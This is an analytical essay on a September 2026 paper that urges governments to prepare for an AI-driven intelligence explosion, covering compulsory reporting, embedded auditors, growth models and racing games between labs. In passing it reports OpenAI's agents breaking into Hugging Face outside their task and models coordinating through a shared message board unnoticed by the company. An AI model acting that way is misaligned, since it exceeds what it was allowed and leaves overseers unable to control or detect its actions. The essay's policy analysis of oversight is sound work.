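# Reporting rules and embedded auditors for frontier AI labs: the proposals of the September 2026 intelligence-explosion paper

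## The September 2026 paper and its terms

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Alan Turing and I. J. Good wrote about versions of the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. In a post of 3 October 2026, reported by Dong (董) in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wrote that many researchers at the frontier have only recently come to believe that an intelligence explosion could happen soon.

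On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors, including Hinton, ask governments to prepare for that possibility. Their first request is for information, because much of the evidence on whether an explosion is coming exists only inside the companies that build AI. They want governments to consider making those companies report it, and perhaps to have independent auditors work inside some of them.

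### Authors and publication

The paper's lead author is Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, according to Gioino (2026) in *We can't trust them completely*. The paper comes from Cambridge University's Programme on AI Science & Policy, where two of the other authors, Christoph Winter and Sören Mindermann, work. GovAI published a summary page under the same title on the same day, and the full text is also on the preprint server arXiv.

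Most of the press attention went to the names. Besides Hinton, the list includes Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who did much of the founding work in deep learning and reinforcement learning respectively. Five of the 22 have posts at large AI companies. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz is chief scientific officer of Microsoft. The economist Anton Korinek lists both Anthropic and the University of Virginia as affiliations. Dawn Song appears under the University of California, Berkeley, but she is also Meta's vice president of AI research, as Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close*, citing The Wall Street Journal. None of the 22 lists Google as an affiliation. The other 17 come from universities and policy organisations, and they include the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

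All the signatories wrote in a personal capacity, Stan reported. Pachocki's signature therefore does not commit OpenAI to anything, and no company has agreed through the paper to admit an auditor. The signatures still have some value as testimony, because a few of the signatories can see the internal figures and think outsiders should see them too.

### The terms

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. It ranges from an engineer accepting a suggested line of code to full automation, in which no research task would need a human. In between, staff hand whole tasks to teams of AI systems and check the results; Anthropic estimates that AI completes 26% of its research work with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues cite an early sign of what full automation might look like: an automated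 pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They add that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The paper's evidence about what is happening inside such companies comes from three of them: Anthropic, which gives figures on automation, and OpenAI and Google, which describe in general terms how widely they use AI.

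Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, often before any public release. It matters here because a company can benefit from a system that is good at AI research from the first day, without selling it. Of the 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 expected companies to keep their advanced research systems for internal use. Chan told reporters in Washington the day after publication that models at this stage "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", in remarks that Gioino recorded.

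Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. They describe the progress of the last few years, by contrast, as rapid but largely steady. Better hardware could contribute to an explosion, and so could better software, which includes algorithms, data, code and the way a company runs its research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive an explosion, of which the software loop is the classic one. Chan and colleagues focus on software because AI systems are quickly getting better at the work that produces software advances, and because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

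The definition of an intelligence explosion is imprecise. It doesn't specify how many years of progress must occur in how many months, or how to measure that progress. The paper acknowledges in a note that a precise definition is tricky and leaves it to future work. This matters little in a paper about long-run dynamics, but it becomes a practical problem when a government wants a company's reports to reveal that an explosion has begun.

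### The feedback loop

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which enlarges the effective research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Two of the paper's 22 authors, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had already made this argument in 2025 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They concluded that the loop is probably strong enough to keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of computing power.

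Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers today. For the workforce claim, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The uncertainty is a factor of ten either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

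This is a generous estimate of capacity. It assumes that AI systems reach expert level while costing about as much to run as today's systems, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity, including what now serves customers. A system that can replace an expert may also think at much greater length than the models in that benchmark did, which would shrink the workforce in proportion. Even so, dividing the low end by a further hundred would still leave twenty thousand researchers, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that the workforce would grow a great deal. It is much less clear how much the extra researchers would speed up research, and according to the paper, the size and duration of any speed-up remain uncertain.

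Other technologies also help improve themselves, as when better chips run better chip-design software, but this isn't called an explosion. According to the September 2026 paper, the difference is how much of the work the technology does. While humans do most of the research, a better AI system speeds up only the part that AI handles, and the human part limits the overall pace. As AI's share grows, each improvement speeds up more of the research. By the paper's calculations, even the current rate of efficiency gains would multiply a fully automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

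Whether progress then accelerates or fades depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The paper expresses this balance as a single number, the returns to research effort. On its central estimates, a year's progress at today's pace would eventually take about five weeks.

### What could stop it

Chan and colleagues state that the productivity gains from automation "have not yet reached the threshold" for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. This threshold is the point at which AI systems can keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in human labour or training compute. A software-driven explosion, as they define it, requires crossing it.

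Several obstacles could keep the loop from running away, and the evidence on them is thin:

- Ideas get harder to find. In fields from farming to drug development, holding progress steady has taken more and more researchers.
- Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.
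- Some tasks may resist automation, and the authors have no empirical data on which ones or on how much those would hold up the rest.
- Some steps simply take time. A frontier training run can last three months or more, however many AI researchers are waiting for the result.

Ord (2026) works out what the last of these implies in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. This constrains the most dramatic scenarios. It weakens the September 2026 paper's claim less, because Ord also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, and such growth could still compress years of progress into months.

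Researchers disagree about how seriously to take all this, partly depending on where they work. In the 25 interviews from August and September 2025, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the AI labs. Lab staff may know more than outsiders, or they may be more enthusiastic, and public data are not enough to tell which.

### Three priorities

The paper argues for acting despite the uncertainty because of what an intelligence explosion might do and how little time it would leave to respond. An explosion could bring medical cures forward by years, but it could also bring dangers forward faster than defences. A virus copies itself, for example, while people have to manufacture and administer every dose of a vaccine. Humans who drop out of the research process may lose the chance and the skill to notice when something has gone wrong. The paper cites the break-in at Hugging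 Face, where OpenAI's agents acted outside their assigned task, as a case of AI systems breaking out of containment. Finally, a state or company could turn a modest lead into a decisive one and escape the checks that now hold it back.

Chan and colleagues set out three priorities for policymakers: gain visibility into AI research automation, work out how governments could steer or restrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for the effects. "Visibility" here means that a government knows how far and how fast companies are automating AI research, and who oversees the work.

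Company reports and embedded auditors both fall under visibility. The reports would go to governments and third-party auditors, and would help them judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, detect whether one has begun, and assess how well humans still oversee the systems involved. The paper also suggests public funding for outside groups that measure these things independently. Because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once an explosion was under way, the paper proposes that governments draw up measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. It makes sense to put visibility first, since governments would have little evidence to act on without it.

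The measures for steering and constraining include safety conditions for continued development, limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, options to pause particular research workloads in data centres, isolated environments for risky systems, and tools to verify international agreements. The measures for preparing society include emergency plans, safeguards on governments' own use of AI, and better medical countermeasures against biological threats. According to the paper, some of these powers are also dangerous, because a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

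### How strong the request is

The paper recommends its goals more strongly than the means of reaching them. It says that policymakers "should urgently" obtain visibility, but only that they "should consider" requiring standard reports. The recommendation for embedded auditors is weaker still. Policymakers should "also consider" more extensive ways of seeing into the companies. For example, they "could" require independent third parties to evaluate AI systems before internal deployment, or to work inside "certain AI companies" and audit or supervise the research there. These third parties might be "accredited private auditors or government evaluation bodies".

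The paper does not demand government auditors in every lab, although a common summary says it does. Jeong (정), in the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (2026), wrote that the researchers had proposed placing resident supervisory staff from the regulator inside the companies. GovAI's own summary is also firmer than the paper. Its first example of how to obtain visibility is supervision "through embedded auditors", ahead of reporting, and it refers to frontier AI companies without the qualifier "certain". Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, came closer to the paper with "independent evaluators".

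The proposal is easy to misread as a call for government inspectors. The paper's models from other industries are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and both are US government agencies. Dong repeated the nuclear comparison when describing the proposal. A reader who remembers that comparison but forgets the wording about private auditors will likely picture a federal inspector with a desk at OpenAI. The text permits that arrangement, but it equally permits an accredited private firm working at two or three companies. A government that considered the idea and rejected it would still have done what the paper asks on this point.

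Chan and colleagues write that stronger reporting and auditing rules are most warranted for companies whose systems are at the frontier in AI research ability, or exceed some meaningful threshold of it. They do not propose a figure for the threshold and leave policymakers to weigh the trade-offs. Both tests concern what a company's AI systems can do in research, so a large firm that only buys its AI from others would probably fall outside both.

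## Why the authors want compulsory disclosure

Chan and colleagues do not set out their case for reporting rules step by step, but it comes down to five claims:

1. The data that would show whether an intelligence explosion is coming exist mostly inside the companies.
2. A company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing.
3. What companies publish by choice is incomplete and uneven.
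4. Existing reporting laws do not ask for the right facts.
5. An explosion would move faster than lawmakers do, so governments have to prepare before it starts.

Some of these points are stronger than others. The argument also depends on a premise missing from the list, that governments would do something useful with the information.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can already test any model that a company releases, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tracks the length of the tasks that the models can complete. But the dispute is about how the company made the model, which these tests don't measure.

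The claim that the decisive data are internal holds well for the causes of AI progress but less well for its pace. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives an example in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026). Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its recent Mythos models began a new, higher trend in capabilities, but the research group Epoch AI, testing from outside, saw no recent speed-up as of August 2026. More tests of released models might settle whether progress has sped up, but they would not show why. More chips, better data and more automation could all produce the same trend, and only the company's records of who did the work, and with how much computing power, can show which of them was responsible.

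How much a company could automate without outsiders knowing depends largely on whether it releases its best systems. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked the 25 researchers discussed earlier whether labs would do so. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason given for keeping models internal was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. Scarce computing power came up in 10, since a chip that is serving customers cannot also run experiments. One interviewee guessed that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries.

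The main argument on the other side was financial. A startup founder pointed out that the labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see revenue. But a company can earn revenue while holding back a model. A PhD student among the interviewees expected labs to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. Outsiders could then learn very little from a steady flow of new products about what the company had in reserve.

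Reporting rules alone are also not enough, because a company may not know what its own systems are doing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to a shared message board. OpenAI detected this only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a reporting rule could not have revealed it earlier.

### Why not leave it to the companies

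Google says it uses AI in almost all work on code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Readers can't compare that statement with Anthropic's percentages or tell from it whether anything has changed since last year. Voluntary reporting is improving, though. Anthropic and OpenAI both published material on the pace of their research in September 2026, the same month as the paper.

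IFP agrees with most of this diagnosis. It wants companies to publish many facts, including how often humans review delegated tasks, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. But it does not recommend "legal mandates to disclose this information". Instead it hopes that employees will press their managers for disclosure and that industry bodies will restore a norm of openness. It would reserve legal duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave. IFP also generally prefers public disclosure, while Chan and colleagues want reports to go to governments and third-party auditors.

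The history of openness that IFP describes counts against its position. OpenAI published the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its size, data and computing power, in 2022. Companies have disclosed little of that kind since, which is why IFP wants to restore the norm. Disclosure of automation figures could easily decline in the same way, because a company that is pulling ahead has the most to lose by publishing them. Voluntary reports may be good enough while progress is steady, but they look least reliable in the situation that worries Chan and colleagues. IFP also thinks the commercial and geopolitical sensitivity of the information is manageable, which removes one of the better arguments against a mandate.

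A standard figure that an auditor can check is the best way to find out whether Anthropic or OpenAI is overstating how much research its systems do. Distrust of the labs is therefore a poor reason to oppose compulsory reports. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is among those who find the labs' warnings odd or self-serving. A company that says it is about to build something world-changing is also talking to its investors, and some of the sceptics whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that labs have an incentive to exaggerate. These doubts are a good reason to discount the labs' announcements and to give less weight to the company names on the September 2026 paper.

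Chan and colleagues say that current legal frameworks either don't adequately cover internal research uses or don't specify what companies must report. IFP takes a similar view of the California and New York laws.

### Why the rules would have to come first

Under the September 2026 paper's central estimates, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. American rule-making on AI has been slower. In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct industry for national defence, to collect information privately from frontier developers. That September it proposed a rule that would have made the reporting permanent, but never finalised it, according to IFP. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that Washington appears to be years from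 consensus on the security risks of advanced AI.

Samuel Hammond, one of the paper's 22 authors, has described a much faster scenario. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he expects that under full automation, an improvement that used to take three to six months will arrive at least every 24 hours. He also extended the trend in release dates and got a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he added that whether such a schedule makes sense is another question. The case for preparing early does not depend on such speeds, because seventeen months is already a short time to write a new reporting regime's definitions and forms, hire its staff and deal with court challenges.

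Governments might well act in time, but without preparation they would probably act badly. Legislatures move quickly in emergencies and tend to pass whatever is ready. IFP worries that political pressure after a serious incident would produce something crude, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow research and also deny new computing power to people working on defences.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology" that spreads at the pace of the organisations adopting it, think an explosion unlikely. If they are right, a standing power to halt research would be a serious and needless burden, but a reporting duty would be a small one. The reports could even support their case, because the paper asks for data on how far computing power, training data and hard-to-automate tasks hold research back. Sceptics currently have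 to argue about those bottlenecks without the labs' data. IFP says any early measure should impose little burden or bring clear benefits even if the risks prove unlikely. Reporting meets that test more easily than any other proposal in the paper.

### What governments would do with the information

The reports would inform three of the paper's measures for steering an intelligence explosion: safety conditions, a speed limit on capabilities, and an option to stop. To apply a safety condition, such as robust monitoring of the AI systems doing the research, a government would need to know how the company monitors those systems and what has gone wrong so far.

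Hammond argues for a speed limit because human slowness used to create gaps between new models, which gave researchers time to test each model and everyone else time to adapt. Automation would remove those gaps, so he wants companies to replace them with artificial "buffers". Daniel Eth, another of the paper's authors, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car, or at least not one that nobody can switch off.

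Limiting the speed of AI progress requires a way to measure it, and nobody has a good one. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long the hardest tasks it can manage would take a human. IFP, citing METR, says that this length doubles roughly every 7 months. Chan and colleagues, also citing METR, say that it did so at first but has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the task length by a little over 3 and the faster one by 16. If a legal limit were set between the two, the same industry would be compliant or in breach depending on which years of data the regulator used. Hammond adds that METR could not evaluate autonomy beyond 13 hours, so the measure stopped working at the top of the range, where a limit would apply.

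Critics fear that limits of this kind would protect the companies already in front. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a game-theoretic study of AI competition, cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz for this concern. A Chatham House commentary of September 2026, *Is AI really getting out of control?*, raises it about the American labs in particular. The effect depends largely on which companies the limit binds. A cap on every company's rate of improvement would keep followers from catching up, whereas a cap on the frontier alone would let them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a slowdown that companies would keep to, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up with the leader. IFP has the opposite concern, that rules enforced only in the United States could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

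A regulator with the option to stop AI work might halt one high-stakes experiment, such as a run in which AI systems train their own successor, while the rest of the data center keeps serving customers. To do this, the regulator would need to tell one workload from another. According to IFP, training and everyday use draw electricity in different patterns, but a company might be able to disguise one as the other. IFP adds that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. For now, a regulator would depend heavily on the company's own account of what its chips are doing.

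The paper warns that a government with the power to stop an experiment could use it to favour a competitor. Even without that power, officials could misuse reports on automation. They could learn from them which company is about to pull ahead, then use that information for military advantage or pass it to a contractor they like. Sending the same reports to independent auditors helps a little, because the government is then not the only outsider holding them. IFP's preference for public disclosure would help more, though companies would lose some commercial secrecy. Neither measure fully removes the risk of misuse, because Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to weaken the checks between branches of government, and confidential early warning would go first to whichever agency received the reports, most likely in the executive.

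### One if-then rule, from threshold to response

IFP prefers a narrower form of control, in which a defined event triggers a response that everyone has planned in advance. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation body, to write the guidelines. IFP gives several thresholds and says that they are illustrations and not proposals. One concerns codebreaking: an AI system develops an efficient method of breaking a major, widely used encryption system such as RSA or AES. With that threshold, the rule might work as follows:

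1. CAISI consults AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators, then publishes the threshold together with a plan for the response.
2. An AI system doing research inside a company finds such a method. At first, only the company knows.
3. The company informs the government. IFP supports federal bills that would require this kind of report for internal models, and one of them, the FRONTIER Act, sets a deadline of 72 hours for critical safety incidents.
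4. The government and the company consider moving researchers and computing power away from automated AI research. Crossing the threshold does not stop the research automatically.
5. The freed resources go to defences (in this case presumably to replacing the broken encryption), to safety research, and to spreading existing AI products. The plan also has to keep the company commercially viable.
6. Automated research picks up again once the safety work allows it.

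The scheme is attractive because people who disagree about how likely an explosion is can still support it. Someone who thinks the threshold is decades away gives up nothing by accepting the rule. IFP also stresses that "paced" research could still improve AI much faster than today, and that, in its view, the present situation does not call for such a response.

The scheme's weak points are the report to the government and the wording of the threshold. A discovery in a laboratory may not count as an "incident", and might then appear only in the periodic risk summaries that the FRONTIER Act would also require. The scheme therefore needs companies to disclose what their internal systems can do, which is close to the disclosure that IFP would leave voluntary. Hammond already credits current models with massive speed-ups in breaking encryption. Whether any of them meets the threshold depends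 on what "efficient" means, and the company that made the discovery would have a strong incentive to read the word narrowly. IFP also gives no test for when automated research may resume.

### Visibility without an agreed response

The companies' own promises suggest what might happen if governments get the reports but agree on nothing else. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded three companies of their commitments. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its abilities outpaced its safety procedures. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing any model that reached the company's critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk. OpenAI said the same year that it would "halt further development" at a critical threshold until strong safeguards were in place.

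OpenAI then declared that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, according to Mowshowitz, but it had no interest in an extended pause, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, still meant to release Astra soon. OpenAI could say that it had kept its promise, which allowed work to continue once safeguards were in place, but the company itself judged whether it had met that condition. Outsiders knew that the threshold had been crossed but had no agreed role in deciding what happened next.

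AI researchers disagree more about how to respond than about the need for information. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through contacts and recommendations. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

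When asked about "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments, the interviewees were split, and even supporters saw problems. A precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, gradually stops tracking the danger it is meant to indicate, while a vague one is impossible to enforce. One lab researcher thought that checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Another interviewee said that a line drawn too early would handicap useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. All of these doubts also apply to IFP's thresholds.

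According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency. The detailed results give no figure for general support, but they list five people who clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked directly. The two findings are compatible, since a person can favour transparency without preferring it to fixed thresholds. The sample was not random, and people who agree to spend an hual hour discussing intelligence explosions probably take the idea more seriously than those who declined. Researchers were already suggesting similar measures a year before the September 2026 paper. The most common suggestions for transparency in the interviews included mandatory reports on research automation and more visibility into internal deployment.

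Disclosed information has some value even without an agreement to slow down. A health agency that expects faster progress in biology can stockpile respirators without anyone's permission, and outside forecasters can correct their estimates. Disclosure may also change how the companies treat one another.

### What rivals learn about each other

Many people at the labs say that they would slow down if their competitors did. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what stops them from slowing down. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the September 2026 paper, discussed their model in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He took from it the lesson "trust, but verify", and argued that any slowdown will need ways of sharing and checking information about AI development. The model supports his conclusion, but with a complication that directly affects the case for reporting rules.

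In the model, each of two firms advances its technology at a fixed speed until it decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. In the version used to study trust, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. While the leading firm is still advancing, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at rate λ. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning. The risk is high enough (λ > α) that each firm would rather stop if the other does too.

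If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop in every equilibrium, because a firm can safely stop first knowing that its rival will notice and follow. If news is delayed, a firm learns of its rival's stop after an average delay of 1/ω, where ω is the speed of news. When ω is below rα/(λ − α + β), where r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium, alongside others in which the firms stop. So far in the analysis, more transparency only helps.

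Distrust complicates this. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops racing. In the illustrative example in *Racing to Ruin*, stopping together is worth 10 times current profit to each firm, racing forever about 1.2 times, and stopping alone beside a rival that never stops about 0.7 times. A firm can also race until it has proof that the other has stopped, and then stop. When news is slow, this is a poor option because the firm risks disaster for a long time while it waits. Faster news makes waiting less risky, so both firms are more tempted to wait for proof that never comes, since neither has stopped.

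Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where a firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being the reasonable type. If news takes longer than about 2.3 time units to arrive on average, one possible equilibrium is for both firms to stop together immediately. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, that equilibrium disappears and both firms race to disaster. Below about 0.6, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and rely on the rival to follow. A modest improvement in transparency can therefore do harm when trust is in a middle range, as it is here. When trust is very low, no amount of transparency prevents disaster.

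*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follow-up from September 2026, addresses the problem of internal deployment more directly. It models firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a constant rate g, on a scale where full-speed development is 1. "Pacing" means keeping capabilities level with safety. Each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a lag L, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before the other finds out. If safety advances at half of full speed and models stay internal for six months, that lead equals three months of full-speed development.

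Fudenberg and Koh show that firms race when the danger is low and can sustain pacing when it is high enough, whatever the length of the lag. In between, under a further limit on how high the risk can climb, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag stays below a certain length. Disclosure matters in this middle case, and they suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking internal research.

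Both models are simple, with two firms and invented parameters, and nobody knows which parameter region matches the real industry. But they reveal a gap in the September 2026 proposal. Its reports would go to governments and auditors, whereas in the models the benefit arises only when the rival learns the facts. A confidential report on Anthropic to the US government, for example, would not reassure anyone at OpenAI. Someone would have to give rivals at least a summary, such as whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing how its systems work. Hammond has suggested an industry consortium under the Defense Production Act, with narrow antitrust exemptions, that could monitor internal deployment and enforce coordinated delays.

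The gap is wider between countries. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. However, President Trump rejects global control of AI, so an international body that collects figures from both countries is unlikely soon. A reporting law for American companies does not need such a body. IFP also sees an opening in the administration's September 2026 dialogue with China on AI risk, and it would rely on the intelligence agencies for information about Chinese labs.

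## Reports on research spending and bottlenecks

Chan and colleagues first propose a group of indicators of how likely an intelligence explosion is. Companies would report how much four things hold back their progress: computing power, data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time. They would also report how they divide research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that do research. A good estimate of r, the returns to research effort, depends on these spending figures.

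### Returns to research effort

Forethought explains r with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Ideas then get harder to find. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes four papers, the pace stays the same, because the workforce and the number of papers needed have both doubled.

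The formal version comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the level of AI software, L the amount of research labour, and g the yearly growth rate of A. Then

g = c × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ divided by β.

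While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. After full automation with a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so L rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for L makes g proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, or A<sup>β(r−1)</sup>. As the software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

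The same equation gives the time until progress is ten times faster. It implies that 1/g falls by β(r − 1) every year. A tenfold rise from the initial growth rate g₀ cuts 1/g by 0.9/g₀, which takes 0.9/(β(r − 1)g₀) years. For example, if β = 1 and g₀ = 1 per year, software initially doubles about every eight months. The tenfold rise then takes 1.0 year if r is 1.9, 4.5 years if r is 1.2, and 18 years if r is 1.05, so small errors in r matter a great deal near the threshold.

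Chan and colleagues get their own result, tenfold in about 17 months, from λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. They add up nine doublings, each taking 76% as long as the one before. The arithmetic holds under either reading of the 4.5 months. The formula gives 17 months if that is the length of the first doubling, during which progress is already accelerating, and 15 months if it is the doubling time at the starting pace.

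Progress could be fast even if r is below 1. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double when full automation begins. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still improves about 30-fold within the first year.

### Where the estimates come from

Chan and colleagues take their central values of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, a 2025 Epoch AI publication by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For software quality, they used existing estimates of training efficiency, meaning how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model to the same performance. They fitted the equation above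 to these data with Bayesian methods.

The 90% intervals, which Chan and colleagues give in an endnote, are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Both measures are also weak. A count of language-model papers misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. For software quality, Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate per field, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Computer chess has much better data, because engine ratings track progress over time, and the central estimate there is about 0.8. Chess engines are a poor guide to frontier AI, but a value below 1 from the cleanest data is still slightly concerning.

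The value of λ is also hard to accept. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Ho and Whitfill concede that such exponents are unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than its parts. But the time to a tenfold speed-up depends on λ − β as well as on r. Lowering λ to 1 with r unchanged lengthens that time from Chan and colleagues' 17 months to about 23.

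Ho and Whitfill also tried a method closer to what a reporting rule would make possible, using OpenAI's own inputs in the years after ChatGPT appeared. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency roughly tripled each year. In logarithms, software grew at 1.1 a year and the combined inputs at about 1.15, with two-thirds of the weight on computing, which gives an r of about 0.96. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 is based only on paper counts and excludes this lower estimate.

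A newer estimate is also close to 1. Training efficiency is arguably the wrong measure, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore relies mainly on how fast it has become cheaper to run freely downloadable models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. He pools this with three training-based estimates and finds efficiency growth of 0.92 a year, against 0.86 for research staff. The ratio of the two is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulation draws, though he warns against reading that share as a probability.

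### Whether experiments need ever more computing power

However many AI researchers a company runs, they have to test their ideas, and most tests use chips. If a useful test has to be nearly as large as the largest current training run, a company with a million AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips will be able to run very few experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the main attempt to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used wages, chip rental prices, headcounts and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years, to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution. This measures how strongly companies shift from staff to computing power when computing becomes relatively cheaper. Labour can stand in for computing power if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, computing power caps what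 extra labour can achieve.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured computing power in the ordinary way, which would allow an explosion. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, which become more expensive as frontier models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also rises. The two results differ because computing has become much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models have grown so fast that a near-frontier experiment has become more expensive.

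Better algorithms do not solve the problem if experiments have to keep up with the frontier. They get more out of the chips used for experiments, but also out of those used for the largest training run, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

Some evidence supports each side. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Work on prompting or fine-tuning also rarely needs large runs, and AI researchers could catch more bugs before a run starts and stop failed runs sooner. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings relatively small gains at low computing power and large gains at high computing power, so a company that had tested it only on a small scale might have underrated it.

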